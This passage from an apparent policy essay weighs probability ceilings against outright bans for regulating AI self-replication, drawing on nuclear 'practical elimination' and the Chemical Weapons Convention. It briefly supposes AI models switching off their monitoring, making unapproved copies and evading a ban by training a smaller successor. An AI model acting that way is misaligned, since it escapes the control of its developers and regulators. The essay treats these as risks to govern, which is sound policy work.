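**Residual risk.** The regulator publishes the upper bound for each approved model and stops approving models when the total reaches one in 500 a year. A developer within the limit must still adopt further safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate. It must also agree with cloud companies on how they would find and shut down an unapproved copy. The IAEA likewise holds that practical elimination of a reactor accident does not remove the need for emergency plans. Approval lasts a year because new knowledge can undermine a safety case.

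**Failures.** The response depends on what went wrong.

| Event | Breach? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, the developer can show only one in 2,000 | No | No release until a redesigned system passes |
| Researchers find that a released model can switch off its monitoring | Not if the developer reports it within 24 hours | The model loses internet access until a new safety case passes |
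| A model makes an unapproved copy | Yes, even if the copy is harmless | Shutdown, and suspension of other models with the same flaw |
| A developer falsifies its evidence | Yes, even if no copy exists | A fine and two years without new releases |

Developers that report an unapproved copy promptly would pay a smaller penalty.

### When the number displaces the ban

A serious problem with a ban that has a numeric standard of proof, such as "one in 10,000", is that companies and officials may treat the number as the real rule. A developer that reaches it has little reason to reduce the risk further, even though any unapproved copy its model later made would still breach the ban.

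Bands are the best way to keep developers from treating a probability ceiling as a target, because the duty to reduce risk continues far below the intolerable level. The worked rule includes the same duty for this reason. Bans derived from a ceiling also avoid the problem, because developers must obey the ban and have no published probability to aim for.

Nuclear regulators avoid it by never relying on a probability alone. But somebody then has to decide what "extremely unlikely" means in each case. The French and German guidelines call this "a matter of judgement", and IRSN wants designers and regulators to discuss it from the earliest stage of a design. That can work for a national regulator with power over the companies it supervises, but the United States and China have no common regulator.

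### When the ban hides the number

Practical elimination also shows how a ban can discourage people from studying the remaining risk. IRSN acknowledges that once an accident counts as practically eliminated, designers do not study its consequences in detail or include them in the formal safety demonstration. It says this should not stop efforts to improve safety and suggests revisiting the issue during periodic reviews.

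French pools for spent nuclear fuel, for example, are outside the containment building, although designers could technically limit the releases from a fuel meltdown there. Regulators have so far accepted this, partly because such accidents develop slowly. Designers must instead show that a meltdown in the pool is practically eliminated. This may well be sensible, but it relies on a claim of elimination where designers could have built a barrier.

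Banning the worst events and estimating the probability of only the rest makes this problem worse. Officials already have some reason not to calculate the risk of an event that a red line prohibits, and they would have more if the law required that risk to be zero. A government that has declared an event impossible may also see no need for an emergency plan.

Bans derived from a ceiling can also hide the probability they are based on. As more data centres open, an escaped copy has more places to run, so the same ability becomes more dangerous. If the original calculation is secret, outsiders cannot tell that the ban has become too weak. Governments could publish the calculation and repeat it every year, but they would have to defend the ceiling in public. A numeric standard of proof and bands avoid the problem by putting the probability in the treaty.

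### Whether a combination inherits the weaknesses of both

A combined limit gives negotiators more to disagree about and creates more ways to evade it. Under the example rule, governments must agree on what counts as a copy and how unlikely copying must be. An AI system could evade the rule by training a smaller successor that is not legally a copy, or a developer could lower its estimate of attempts from ten a year to five.

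But the ban can also expose bad estimates. If 20 developers have each correctly shown an annual risk of at most one in 10,000, an unapproved copy should appear at most about once in 500 years. Suppose a regulator is 90% confident in those figures and gives a 10% chance that the true risks are 100 times higher. If a copy appears in the first year, the regulator's confidence should fall from 90% to about 9%. Regulators can't check estimates of extinction risk this way, and they can check these only if someone detects and reports the copy.

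Touzet and colleagues' design reduces the overlap by placing each danger under either a ban or an estimate. That works well for uses such as AI launch authority, but badly for behaviours such as self-replication, which developers can only predict.

A combined limit might be easier to negotiate if it were structured like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which puts its ban in the main text and its lists and quantities in annexes that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. In 2019, the year after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the parties agreed to add Novichoks to the list of most dangerous chemicals without reopening the treaty. An AI treaty could likewise put the ban on self-replication in its main text and the one-in-10,000 ceiling in an annex. Rival governments could then sign the ban before they agreed on the number, and tighten it as evidence improved. If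 they never agreed on the annex, each government would decide for itself how much proof to demand from its companies.
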